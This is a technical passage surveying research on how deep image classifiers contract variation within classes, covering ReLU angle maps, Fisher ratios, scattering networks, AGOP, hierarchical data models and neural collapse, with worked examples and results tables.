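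cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π

*Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) takes this formula from earlier work by Cho and Saul and plots it next to samples from a simulated layer with 1,000 outputs. For inputs at right angles, the new cosine is 1/π, or about 0.32. Rectified outputs are never negative, so even two opposite inputs end up only 90° apart. With weights scaled so that the layer preserves lengths on average, the formula gives these values:

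| Angle before | Cosine before | Cosine after | Squared distance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.940 | 0.944 | 93% |
| 60° | 0.500 | 0.609 | 78% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.318 | 68% |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 50% |

The layer shrinks all distances, and it shrinks large ones the most. This works against classification, because images of the same class usually make smaller angles with each other than with images of other classes. For example, if two cat images are 20° apart and a truck image is 90° from both, the squared distance between the cat images is 0.060 times their squared distance to the truck image before the layer and 0.082 times after it.

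Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, had reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that random layers shrink distances between inputs at small angles to each other the most, and therefore separate any classes with clearly different angles. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, recalculated the expected distance and found that one term had the wrong sign. By then, several other papers had repeated the original claim.

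According to *Better NTK Conditioning* (2023), the same formula holds at every layer of a wide ReLU network before training, so we can apply it repeatedly. Two inputs that start at right angles have a cosine of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) reports that a very deep untrained network sends all inputs to the same output. Depth alone therefore draws all images together, including cats and trucks, so training has to make the contraction depend on class.

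Other untrained networks can push inputs apart instead. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) studied random networks that use the S-shaped nonlinearity tanh. When the weights are small, any two inputs converge as they pass through the layers, but above a critical weight size, nearby inputs move apart. The labels have no influence in either case.

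Random layers can still make classes separable by a flat boundary. Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021), in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, proved that two wide enough random ReLU layers with random biases do this with high probability for any two bounded sets with some minimum distance between them. This includes finite sets of points with arbitrary labels, although the width the theorem requires grows as a power of the number of points. If each class lies in its own low-dimensional flat subspace, one random layer is enough. In experiments on artificial data of this kind, *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) reports perfect accuracy on training and test points. A network can therefore make its classes linearly separable without contracting them, so the contraction needs a separate explanation.

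### Why a linear map cannot raise the Fisher ratio

Zarka and colleagues looked for operations that a layer could use to improve the Fisher ratio. They first ruled out the linear step on its own. Suppose a layer multiplies every feature vector by an invertible matrix A. The within-class covariance becomes AΣ_WAᵀ and the between-class covariance becomes AΣ_BAᵀ, so the new Fisher matrix is

(AΣ_WAᵀ)⁻¹ AΣ_BAᵀ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹ Σ_W⁻¹Σ_B Aᵀ

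An invertible linear map A leaves the Fisher ratio unchanged, because A and its inverse cancel in the middle of the product and the two outer factors cancel when we take the trace. A linear map that discards some directions can only lower the ratio or leave it unchanged. The ratio is an average squared distance of the class means from their centre in rescaled features, and dropping directions cannot make a distance longer.

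The transformation also cannot lower the error of the best linear classifier, because any linear classifier on the transformed features has an equally accurate counterpart on the original features.

Zarka and colleagues showed that a layer cannot lower the Fisher ratio if some linear map can recover the layer's input from its output. A linear map cannot raise the ratio, so the ratio at the output must be at least as high as at the input.

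### Separating classes that share a mean

A ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so it usually loses information. It loses none if the weight vectors come in opposite pairs, because one output is then max(u, 0), its partner is max(−u, 0), and their difference is u. Such a layer has a linear inverse as long as the weight vectors span the input space.

Zarka and colleagues also require the weight matrix F to be a tight frame, which means that FᵀF is the identity matrix and all the weight vectors have the same length. A tight frame preserves lengths and angles, like a rotation into a space with more coordinates. In two dimensions, for example, four vectors of length 1/√2 pointing right, left, up and down form a tight frame. The choice of frame determines the directions along which the ReLU separates positive from negative values.

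This kind of layer can separate classes that no linear classifier can. Suppose one coordinate u has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero in both classes, but a standard deviation of 1 in class A and 3 in class B. The class means coincide, so the Fisher ratio is 0. If a Gaussian variable has mean zero and standard deviation s, its positive part has a mean of s/√(2π), or about 0.40s. The ReLU thus turns the difference in spread into a difference in mean, and both outputs of the pair have a mean of 0.40 for class A and 1.20 for class B.

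Adding the two outputs gives |u|, which has a mean of 0.80 in class A and 2.39 in class B. The between-class variance of |u| is 0.64 and its average within-class variance is 1.82, so the trace of the Fisher matrix rises from 0 to 0.35. The classes still overlap a lot along one such coordinate, but with 100 independent coordinates of the same kind, the trace would be 35.

A wide random layer also has an approximate linear inverse. If we multiply each weight vector by its output and add the results, we get approximately a multiple of the input. The angle map crowds images together, but it doesn't make them harder for a linear classifier to separate.

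### Removing spread with a threshold

If the class means already differ, a layer can also improve the Fisher ratio by pulling each class towards its mean. Zarka and colleagues use soft-thresholding for this. It moves every number towards zero by a fixed amount λ and sets it to zero if its size is below λ:

ρ(u) = sign(u) · max(|u| − λ, 0)

Donoho and Johnstone developed this method in the 1990s to remove noise from signals. It works when a signal has a few large coefficients and many small ones, while the noise is spread evenly over all of them. Here the class centre is treated as the signal and the variation within the class as the noise.

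Suppose the features have 1,000 coordinates. The centre of a class has the value 3 in one coordinate and zero in the other 999, and the images scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every coordinate. The total within-class variance is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. A threshold of 0.37 sets almost all of the 999 small values to exactly zero, and only about one image in five keeps a nonzero value in any of those coordinates. The large coordinate drops from about 3 to about 2.63 and keeps its variance of 0.01. The total within-class variance therefore falls from 10 to about 0.01, while the class centre moves by only 0.37.

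The theorem of Zarka and colleagues covers a more general case. It describes each class as a mixture of many round Gaussian clusters with the same standard deviation σ in all d coordinates. It also assumes that the cluster centres are sparse in the chosen basis: if we sort the coefficients of a centre by size, the r-th largest must shrink in proportion to r⁻ˢ, with s greater than 1/2. Write Σ_M for the average covariance of the cluster centres around their class means. Before thresholding,

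Tr(Σ_W) = Tr(Σ_M) + σ²d

With the threshold λ = σ√(2 log d), the new within-class variance is at most

2 Tr(Σ_M) + C σ^(2−1/s) log d

where C is a constant that does not depend on σ or d. The squared distance by which each class mean moves is also at most a constant times σ^(2−1/s) log d. The noise inside the clusters thus used to grow in proportion to the number of coordinates, but afterwards its bound grows only with the logarithm. Going from a thousand coordinates to a million multiplies the original noise by 1,000 and the bound by 2.

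The bound is weak for a class whose clusters lie far apart, because it doubles the term for the spread between cluster centres. A class of, for example, cats seen from the front and cats seen from behind may therefore stay just as spread out. Zarka and colleagues also point out that their bounds aren't precise enough to prove how much the Fisher ratio increases. The result depends on finding a basis in which the class centres are sparse, which their networks have to learn during training.

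An ordinary ReLU layer can perform soft-thresholding using only pairs of opposite weight vectors and a bias of −λ, because ρ(u) = max(u − λ, 0) − max(−u − λ, 0). With a smaller threshold, the same layer can partly separate the class means and partly reduce the spread around them.

Zarka and colleagues tested these operations in networks with one hidden layer, a learned frame and a fixed threshold. On the centred digits of MNIST, soft-thresholding had an error of 1.4%, and both the absolute value and the thresholded ReLU had 1.3%. On CIFAR-10, soft-thresholding did clearly worse, with an error of 34.8% against 28.1% for the absolute value and 26.5% for the thresholded ReLU. The average images of different digits already look different, but objects in CIFAR-10 appear in arbitrary positions, so each class averages out to an almost uniform image that differs from the others mainly in colour.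 A layer has to separate these means before pulling images towards them helps.

Fixing the threshold limits what these networks can compute. Zarka and colleagues constructed a problem in which labels depend on distance from the origin, and these networks have an error of at least 25% on it at any width. This limit doesn't seem to matter for photographs. Comparable networks with learned biases had errors of about 25% on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% on MNIST.

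### A classifier built from these operations

To make a deep network, Zarka and colleagues started from the scattering transform, which repeats a fixed set of filters followed by rectifiers. The filters are wavelets, small wave patterns whose outputs, once rectified and averaged over phase, change little when an image shifts or deforms slightly. Each pattern has one of eight directions and one of four phases, which set the position of the peaks of the wave. The steps are:

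1. Apply the wavelets and a blurring filter to the image, and keep every second position in each direction.
2. Rectify the outputs of the wavelets, but not the blurred image.
3. Treat the results as new images and repeat.

Patterns half a wave apart are exact opposites, so each round has a linear inverse and can't lower the Fisher ratio. But each round multiplies the amount of data by 8.25. The standard scattering transform therefore averages over the phases and drops every path that passes through more than two wavelets, and both reductions can lower the ratio.

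Zarka and colleagues then replaced the fixed reductions with learned projections, which combine the channels in the same way at every position. Next, they added a learned tight frame with a threshold after each projection. All versions used fixed wavelets and a final linear classifier.

| Network | CIFAR-10 error | Fisher ratio | ImageNet top-1 error | Fisher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering transform | 27.7% | 12 | 73.0% | 2.0 |
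| With learned projections | 12.8% | 20 | 42.3% | 18 |
| With soft-thresholding as well | 8.0% | 43 | 31.4% | 51 |
| With thresholded ReLUs instead | 7.6% | 41 | 29.7% | 44 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) or ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 8.8% | – | 30.2% | – |

Top-1 error is the share of images whose highest-scoring class is wrong. The final network matches the ResNets on both datasets, although it learns no spatial filters and no added constants before the classifier. The operations are therefore sufficient for good accuracy, at least when combined with fixed wavelets and learned projections. This does not show that a ResNet works the same way. The scattering network for ImageNet also has more parameters, 31.2 million compared with 11.7 million in ResNet-18.

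Only part of the first improvement comes from learning, because the versions with learned projections also repeat the filters four times instead of three on CIFAR-10 and six times instead of four on ImageNet.

For the final CIFAR-10 network, Zarka and colleagues measured the Fisher ratio at every layer on the training images:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
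| Fisher ratio | 1.8 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 22 | 25 | 40 |

The Fisher ratio for raw pixels is 1.8 in this comparison, which uses the training images, and 6.7 on the test images. Zarka and colleagues chose the larger training set because estimates of the ratio are unstable with so many coordinates and few images.

Odd-numbered layers apply wavelets, rectifiers and a projection, while even-numbered layers apply a frame and a threshold. The projections can discard useful directions, and the ratio falls from 13 to 11 at layer 3 and stays at 15 at layer 5. The first layer multiplies the ratio by about 6, but the other three odd-numbered layers together leave it almost unchanged. The four even-numbered layers together multiply it by nearly 4. Their thresholded ReLUs can separate means as well as reduce spread, so we can't tell from the ratio how much each effect contributes.

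The same three researchers later found that a network can work without the thresholds. In *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021) built a scattering network whose only nonlinearity removes the phase of each wavelet output and keeps its size. Like the earlier network, it has fixed wavelets and learned combinations of channels. Its error was 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 35.9% on ImageNet. When they also passed on a copy of each output with its phase intact, the errors fell to 7.7% and 30.1%, practically the same as in the earlier network with thresholds.

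Replacing phase removal with soft-thresholding made the network considerably less accurate, even with learned thresholds. Guth and colleagues conclude that deep networks make classes linearly separable by removing phases. Their explanation resembles the Gaussian calculation. When objects can appear in slightly different positions, a wavelet output averages to zero in every class, but its magnitude can have a different average in each. Thresholding is one way to reduce the spread within classes, but accurate classification does not require it.

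### Contraction by the weight matrices

Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, locate most of the contraction in the linear part of each layer. Their account uses the average gradient outer product, or AGOP, which shows the directions in which a network's scores are most sensitive to its input. For a network f with K scores and N training images, it is

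AGOP = (1/N) Σᵢ J(xᵢ) J(xᵢ)ᵀ

Column k of J(x) is the gradient of score k with respect to the input x. If the only score is three times the first coordinate and doesn't depend on the second, its gradient is (3, 0) everywhere. The AGOP then has 9 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying an input by the square root of this matrix stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 3 and sets the second to zero, which removes variation that doesn't affect the score. We can compute an AGOP for any layer by taking the gradients with respect to that layer's input.

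To test the idea in isolation, Beaglehole and colleagues used a procedure called the Deep Recursive Feature Machine, which builds a network one layer at a time without the usual gradient training. At each layer it:

1. scales all feature vectors to the same length;
2. fits a smooth function that predicts the labels from the features;
3. computes the AGOP of that function and multiplies the features by its square root;
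4. passes the result through a random nonlinear layer.

On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the training images of each class had nearly merged into a single point after 18 rounds. Beaglehole and colleagues measured this contraction by the ratio of within-class to between-class variance, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B). Multiplying by the AGOP produced all of the decrease in this ratio, while the random layers increased it slightly.

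The angle map explains this last result. The ratio rises because distances between classes shrink more than distances within them. An appendix to their paper instead attributes the rise to random layers increasing the distances between points, but the formula quoted there implies that all distances shrink.

A linear example shows why the AGOP can collapse classes. Suppose the fitted function f(x) = βᵀx predicts every training label exactly, so that βᵀx = y. Its AGOP is ββᵀ, and multiplying an image's features by this matrix gives ββᵀx = βy. The result depends only on the label, so a single multiplication maps all training images of a class to the same point. An exact linear fit always exists if the feature vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as images. Because such a fit then exists even for wrong labels, this argument explains why training images contract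 but doesn't show that new images will.

Beaglehole and colleagues then examined networks trained in the usual way. Every weight matrix W has a singular value decomposition, W = USVᵀ. When W is applied to a vector, Vᵀ rotates it, S stretches or shrinks each coordinate separately, and U rotates the result. Rotation changes neither trace, so U does not affect their ratio. Any change in the ratio must come from SVᵀ or from the ReLU that follows.

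They measured the ratio before each layer, after SVᵀ, and after U and the ReLU. They tested five fully connected layers with 512 outputs each, either as a network of their own or on top of a ResNet-18 or a VGG-11. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In all combinations, most of the decrease in the ratio came from SVᵀ, and the ReLU directly contributed little. The ReLU is still necessary, because without it the whole network would be a linear function and could not fit the training labels.

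The link between this result and the AGOP is less direct. S and V determine the matrix WᵀW, which previous work had found to resemble the layer's AGOP in many trained networks. The chain rule may explain this resemblance, since the gradient with respect to a layer's input is Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to the numbers just before the ReLU. If the gradients with respect to those numbers are spread evenly over all directions, the AGOP is proportional to WᵀW.

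WᵀW had an average correlation of 0.74 with the square root of the AGOP, for the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for the fully connected network on MNIST. Beaglehole and colleagues estimate that chance would give at most about 0.04. The match is strong but far from exact, so the measurements show directly that the weights contract the classes, but only indirectly that they do so through the AGOP. All the networks started from small random weights, because the match is most reliable then. The decomposition doesn't cover convolutional layers, which make up most of a ResNet.

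### Whether the two accounts conflict

Zarka and colleagues proved that a linear map can't improve the Fisher ratio, while Beaglehole and colleagues found that the linear part of a layer does most of the contracting. Both are right, because they use different measures. Suppose the means of two classes differ only in the first coordinate, with a between-class variance of 9. Within each class, the two coordinates vary independently, with a variance of 1 in the first and 9 in the second. Now let a linear map shrink the second coordinate by a factor of 10:

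| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B) | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Tr(Σ_W⁻¹Σ_B) | 9 | 9 |

Images of the same class are now much closer together relative to the distance between the class means, so the ratio of traces falls sharply. The best linear classifier could already ignore the second coordinate, so it does no better than before and the Fisher ratio stays at 9.

Within a layer, the nonlinearity can therefore turn differences that no linear classifier can use into differences between class means. The next weight matrix can then shrink variation along directions that don't help to tell the classes apart. Zarka and colleagues similarly describe their learned projections as removing variation that is useless for classification and using the separation that earlier nonlinear layers have produced.

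The accounts differ on whether the nonlinearity itself reduces the spread within classes, and the experiments can't settle this because each restricts one of the two mechanisms. Zarka and colleagues forced their frames to have singular values between 0.99 and 1.01. Such a frame can't shrink one direction more than another, so apart from the projections, which can drop directions, the thresholds must have reduced the spread. The fully connected layers in Beaglehole and colleagues' experiments had no added constants, so their ReLUs could only apply a threshold of zero. An ordinary convolutional network with added constants and unrestricted weights could use both mechanisms, but neither group measured both the Fisher ratio and the ratio of traces before and after each ReLU in such a network.

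## Which variations within a class are removed, and why those

A layer can shrink variation in some directions and keep it in others, but training has to find the right directions. One explanation of how it does so starts with changes to an image that preserve its class. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if the camera moves slightly to the left, so a classifier can ignore that change. If a network becomes insensitive to most such changes, it gives all images of a class similar features.

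### Changes that preserve the class

*Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* (Mallat, 2016) describes changes that preserve an image's class as symmetries. If f(x) is the correct class of an image x, and g.x is the image after a change g, then g is a symmetry when f(g.x) = f(x) for every image. Applying two symmetries in a row gives another symmetry, so together they form a group. Most changes are only local symmetries, which preserve the class up to a certain size. For example, a handwritten 1 is still a 1 when bent slightly, but bending it further can turn it into a 7.

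Images have so many pixels that hardly any training images are close neighbours, so a photograph's nearest neighbours do not show how it could change without changing class. Mallat therefore looks for class-preserving changes that are common to all images. Shifts are one example, but they have only two parameters, horizontal and vertical, so ignoring them removes little variation. Smooth deformations, or diffeomorphisms, move each part of the image by a slightly different amount and have far more parameters, so a network that ignores them removes much more variation.

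The deformed versions of an image form a curved surface in pixel space, which a linear map can't remove. The network first needs a transformation Φ that makes the surface nearly flat. Mallat's condition is

‖Φ(g.x) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C · |g| · ‖x‖

where |g| is the size of the deformation and C is a constant. Under this condition, small deformations move the features almost in proportion to their size, so the deformed versions lie close to a flat subspace. The next weight matrix can then project out its directions. Raw pixels don't meet the condition. Moving a thin line by its own width changes the pixels as much as erasing it and drawing it somewhere else.

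The contraction must not merge different classes, so Mallat also requires images of different classes to stay at least some distance ε apart at every layer. This is hardest for images near a class boundary. Mallat proposes that the filters send images on opposite sides of the boundary to different channels. For example, taking absolute values merges 3 and −3 in a single channel, but with two channels it leaves the distance between (3, 0) and (0, 3) unchanged.

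In deeper layers, the variations removed could include rotations, changes in lighting and eventually differences between styles of chair. Mallat calls this only a framework. The network never explicitly computes the groups of transformations, and the paper analyses architectures but does not prove that training finds the right filters.

### How pooling removes a shift

Consider a row of eight pixels that shows a bright bar, and the same bar one pixel further right:

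0 0 5 5 0 0 0 0

0 0 0 5 5 0 0 0

The squared distance between the two images is 50. One channel subtracts from each pixel its left neighbour and then applies a rectifier. This leaves only the left edge of the bar, as a 5 in the third position for the first image and in the fourth for the second, so the squared distance is still 50. Pooling combines the values at different positions, here by adding them, and gives 5 for both images. Without the rectifier, the left edge would contribute 5 and the right edge −5, so the sum would be zero for every bar.

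A bar three pixels wide also gives 5, so this channel loses the width along with the position. If the width determines the class, a second channel can preserve it by adding up three neighbouring pixels, subtracting 10 and applying a rectifier. After pooling, the two channels give (5, 0) for the narrow bar and (5, 5) for the wide one, wherever the bar is. The network can therefore discard the position and keep the width, as long as it detects the width before pooling.

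*How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) found that networks learn to pool even in their ordinary convolutional layers. A filter with equal weights computes an average over neighbouring positions. Training VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 made the filters in layers 2 to 6 smoother, and so closer to such averages. On ImageNet this happened in every layer except the first.

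Networks can also pool across channels by combining the outputs of different filters. If one filter is a rotated copy of another, the sum of their outputs changes little when the image rotates by that angle. Tomasini and colleagues randomly rewired the connections between channels while keeping every filter intact, which destroys pooling across channels but not across positions. The networks lost part of their stability to deformations, so both kinds of pooling contribute to it.

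### Stability to deformations on CIFAR-10

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, tested whether more accurate networks are less sensitive to smooth deformations. They compared the effect of a deformation with that of random noise of the same size:

R = median of ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / median of ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²

Here f is the network's output, x is a test image and τx is a randomly deformed copy. The length of the noise vector η equals the average distance between an image and its deformed copy. The deformations typically moved points at the centre of the image by about one pixel. A value of 1 means the output is equally sensitive to deformations and to noise, and a value below 1 means it is less sensitive to deformations than to noise.

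Before training, R was close to 1. After training, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 for ResNets and EfficientNets (a more recent family of convolutional networks) on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For LeNet, an early convolutional network, R fell only to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10. For a fully connected network, it rose above 1.

Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, test error was about 0.2√R, and the correlation between the logarithms of error and R was 0.97. The formula gives an error of about 6% for R = 0.1 and 2% for R = 0.01. Networks needed about 1,000 training images before R fell below its starting value, and R kept falling as the training set grew. Within a trained network, R fell steadily from layer to layer.

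Sensitivity to deformations alone was a much weaker predictor of error. More accurate networks were also more sensitive to noise, and some became more sensitive to deformations when trained on more data. Training therefore makes the output change more steeply overall, but less steeply along deformations than in other directions. Petrini and colleagues suggest that accurate networks need steep changes near class boundaries. If a network's output doesn't change under deformations, two training images on either side of a boundary also determine where the boundary lies between deformed versions of them. In a simplified task, Tomasini and colleagues found another reason for the sensitivity to noise. Rectified noise is never negative, so it adds up during pooling instead of cancelling out.

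The correlation does not show that stability to deformations causes accuracy. The 15 architectures differ in many ways, and one that learns useful patterns more easily could do better on both measures. For example, pretraining an EfficientNet on ImageNet improved both its accuracy and its stability. Testing whether stability itself improves accuracy would require an experiment that changes only stability. Stability to one-pixel deformations also doesn't explain why a black cat on a sofa has features similar to those of a white cat on a lawn, because such deformations only produce near copies of an image.

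Accuracy alone does not determine how invariant a classifier's features are. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes image classifiers whose features include coordinates that the final classifier ignores. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, changing these coordinates altered how strongly the features responded to flips and crops without changing any predictions.

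### Classes built from interchangeable parts

Two cats can differ in shape as well as position. One may have pointed ears and the other folded ears, and a classifier has to treat both as cat ears. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues studied this kind of variation in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, using artificial data from their random hierarchy model.

In this model, each class can be represented by m different combinations of s parts. Each part can in turn be represented by m different combinations of s smaller parts, and so on for L levels. Combinations that represent the same class or part are called synonyms. The combinations are chosen at random, except that no combination can represent two different classes or parts.

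Take two classes, two levels, two parts and two synonyms, with these rules:

- Class 1 becomes AB or CA, and class 2 becomes AC or BB.
- A becomes pq or rp, B becomes qp or rr, and C becomes pp or qr.

Each class has eight possible four-letter inputs. The inputs pqqp and rprr both come from AB and belong to class 1, although they differ in every position. The inputs pqqp and pqqr differ in only one letter, but pqqr comes from AC and belongs to class 2. A classifier that relies on similarity between raw inputs would get both comparisons wrong.

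A deep network can solve the problem one level at a time. Its first layers give pq and rp the same features, and do the same for the synonyms of B and for those of C. The inputs pqqp and rprr then have identical features. The next layers only have to give AB and CA one set of features, and AC and BB another.

The training labels never mention A, B or C, but the network can find the synonyms from how often each pair occurs in each class. Here are the counts for the first two letters over all 16 inputs:

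| First pair | Inputs in class 1 | Inputs in class 2 | Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| pq | 2 | 2 | A |
| rp | 2 | 2 | A |
| qp | 0 | 2 | B |
| rr | 0 | 2 | B |
| pp | 2 | 0 | C |
| qr | 2 | 0 | C |

Synonyms have the same counts because the class determines only the part, and the choice among the part's synonyms is random. Cagnetta and colleagues studied a simplified network that receives only the first group of letters. They showed that the first step of gradient descent changes the hidden features of each combination by an amount that depends only on its counts. Combinations with equal counts therefore keep equal features.

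This helps explain why unseen inputs land near their class. In a larger version of the model, leaving one input out of the training set hardly changes the counts. Once the network has learned from other inputs which combinations are synonyms, it gives the omitted input almost the same features as inputs with the same parts.

### How many training examples this takes

A small training set gives inaccurate counts. Let v be the number of different parts at each level, n_c the number of classes and P the number of training examples. Combinations that are not synonyms differ in their class frequencies by a relative amount of about √(mv/mᴸ). The random error from having only P examples is about √(n_c·m·v/P). The two are equal when

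P = n_c · mᴸ

and with more examples than this, the real differences stand out. In the experiments, deep convolutional networks began to classify new inputs correctly at about this number. With eight classes, eight synonyms, two parts and three levels, it is 4,096 examples out of about 16.8 million possible inputs. Doubling the number of synonyms would multiply it by eight. Networks with only one hidden layer needed a number proportional to all possible inputs.

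Cagnetta and colleagues also replaced combinations with their synonyms and measured how much the features changed. The features became insensitive to synonyms at all levels at once, at the same training set size where the test error fell. According to *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026), the lowest level is the hardest to learn from the labels and determines how much data the network needs.

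When Cagnetta and colleagues chose rules that made every combination equally common in every class, test accuracy stayed close to chance even when the training set contained more than 90% of all inputs. The networks were large enough to fit their training data, but they could no longer identify synonyms from how often each combination appeared in each class.

The formula began as an estimate supported by experiments. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, then proved that a deep convolutional network can learn the model from roughly mᴸ examples, apart from smaller factors. The proof shows that at each level, synonyms get nearly the same features and other combinations stay a minimum distance apart. It assumes that no combination is too rare and that combinations with different meanings have clearly different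 class frequencies. The network must also be given the number of parts in a group, and it is trained one layer at a time, with random cosine and sine features in place of rectifiers. Ren and colleagues did not prove that shallow networks need far more data.

Labels may not be necessary for this kind of invariance. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that networks trained to generate data from the random hierarchy model also become less sensitive to synonyms as the training set grows.

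The model may also explain the correlation that Petrini and colleagues found. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, added empty positions between the parts, so that parts could move slightly without changing the class. Networks learned the task and became insensitive to both these movements and synonyms at the same training set size. Shifting a part or replacing it with a synonym leaves its relation to the class unchanged, so the network can group both kinds of variants in the same way. On this account, stability to deformations indicates that a network has also learned which parts are interchangeable.

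### Classes as manifolds of the same kind

In *For Manifold Learning, Deep Neural Networks can be Locality Sensitive Hash Functions* (2021), Dikkala, Kaplun and Panigrahy describe variation within a class by continuous parameters. They write each image as x = F(γ, θ), where the vector γ identifies the class manifold and θ gives the position on it, such as the pose or the lighting. The function F is the same for all classes. Their theorem gives conditions under which the features depend on γ and hardly at all on θ. They compare this to locality-sensitive hashing, which stores similar items under the same key.

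A simple case shows why training would remove θ. Suppose a network predicts a label as aγ + cθ, where the label depends only on γ, and θ is independent of γ with mean zero. The term cθ adds c² times the variance of θ to the average squared error. If training also penalises large weights, as is common, a nonzero c increases that penalty too. The best value of c is therefore zero. In a small training set, θ can correlate with the label by chance, so the network needs enough images to find this solution.

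The theorem covers a network with one wide layer of fixed random weights and rectifiers, followed by two trained linear layers. Its main conditions are that:

- a smooth function can recover γ from the image;
- the vectors γ of different classes point in clearly different directions;
- the training set contains enough manifolds and enough points on each.

The features r(x) from the first trained layer then have variance at most ε within most manifolds, while the average squared distance between points on different manifolds stays above a constant. This also holds for new points and for most new manifolds from the same source, so a single labelled example is enough to recognise a new class. The required number of manifolds and points grows as a power of the number of coordinates in γ, and the exponent increases as ε shrinks.

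For curved manifolds, Dikkala and colleagues add a penalty on the variance of the features within each manifold, which directly encourages contraction on the training images. Standard training doesn't include this penalty, so the theorem for curved manifolds doesn't explain why ordinary training contracts the classes. It does show that the contraction can carry over to new images.

They also measured the ratio of distances between classes to distances within them. It was between 10.8 and 26.8 on artificial data that met the assumptions, but 3.36 on MNIST and only 1.46 on CIFAR-10, with a five-layer convolutional network trained without the extra penalty.

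### How well natural images meet the assumptions

Symmetries, synonyms and shared manifolds link new images to the training images, but only if natural images have these structures. A description of the training features alone does not provide this link.

Small shifts and deformations rarely change what a photograph shows, so Mallat's assumption is reasonable for them. It is less clear whether photographs resemble the random hierarchy model, because the model's parts have fixed places and unambiguous meanings, whereas a dark patch in a photograph could be an eye or a nose. *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) provides some indirect evidence for a hierarchy. It used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to reconstruct ImageNet images from noisy versions. As the noise increased, small details changed gradually,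 but beyond a certain level the class was suddenly lost, as a hierarchical model predicts.

Cagnetta and colleagues also applied their formula to CIFAR-10. With three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, it gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 training images, comparable to the number modern networks need. This is weak support, because they assumed the numbers of levels and synonyms and the resulting range is wide. Tomasini and Wyart note that a direct test would require a way to exchange synonyms in real photographs, which did not exist when they wrote.

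A more basic problem for the manifold account is that the cats in CIFAR-10 are different animals, not all views of one standard cat. One could give each animal its own manifold, but then the theorem would not explain why different cats have similar features.

Classes share many variations, such as rotation and lighting, but networks do not reliably apply what they learn about these in one class to another. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, trained networks on randomly rotated Japanese characters, with 4,828 images in the largest class and five in the smallest. Rotating an image changed the networks' predictions much more for small classes than for large ones. This difference remained when all classes had the same number of original characters and differed only in how many rotated copies the network saw.

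In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) trained three types of network on MNIST digits in eight orientations, but left out the upright images of one digit. All three networks were considerably less accurate on the missing images than on ordinary test images, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help. Accuracy improved when the training set included more angles, so that the missing orientation had closer neighbours. According to their theory, which treats networks as infinitely wide, the networks fill small gaps between the examples of a class but do not infer a general rule about rotation from the other digits. A new image is therefore most likely to be mapped near its class if the training images of that class already include similar variations.

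## The state of the last layer at the end of training

Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the network gives an image of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat", it classifies the image correctly, but the image still adds 0.105 to the loss. The weights therefore keep changing after the network classifies every training image correctly. Papyan and colleagues call this part of training the terminal phase, and found that the last layer then moves towards neural collapse.

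### Four properties

The score of class k is ⟨w_k, h⟩ + b_k, the sum of the last-layer features h weighted by w_k, plus a constant b_k. Neural collapse consists of four trends, which papers number NC1 to NC4:

1. The within-class variation vanishes: Σ_W → 0.
2. The class means become equally spaced around the overall mean. All the lengths ‖μ_k − μ_G‖ become equal, and the cosine between any two of the vectors μ_k − μ_G tends to −1/(K − 1).
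3. The weights align with the class means: w_k/‖w_k‖ − (μ_k − μ_G)/‖μ_k − μ_G‖ → 0.
4. The network's decisions match the nearest-class-mean rule: the class with the largest ⟨w_k, h⟩ + b_k is the class with the smallest ‖h − μ_k‖.

Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, later stated the first property more precisely as Σ_B⁺Σ_W → 0, which takes the spread between classes into account. Collapse is a limit that networks approach to different degrees, and the within-class covariance never reached zero in the paper's experiments.

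### How far apart K classes can be

The value −1/(K − 1) follows from a calculation. The vectors μ_k − μ_G add up to zero because μ_G is the average of the class means. If they all have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This must be zero, so c = −1/(K − 1).

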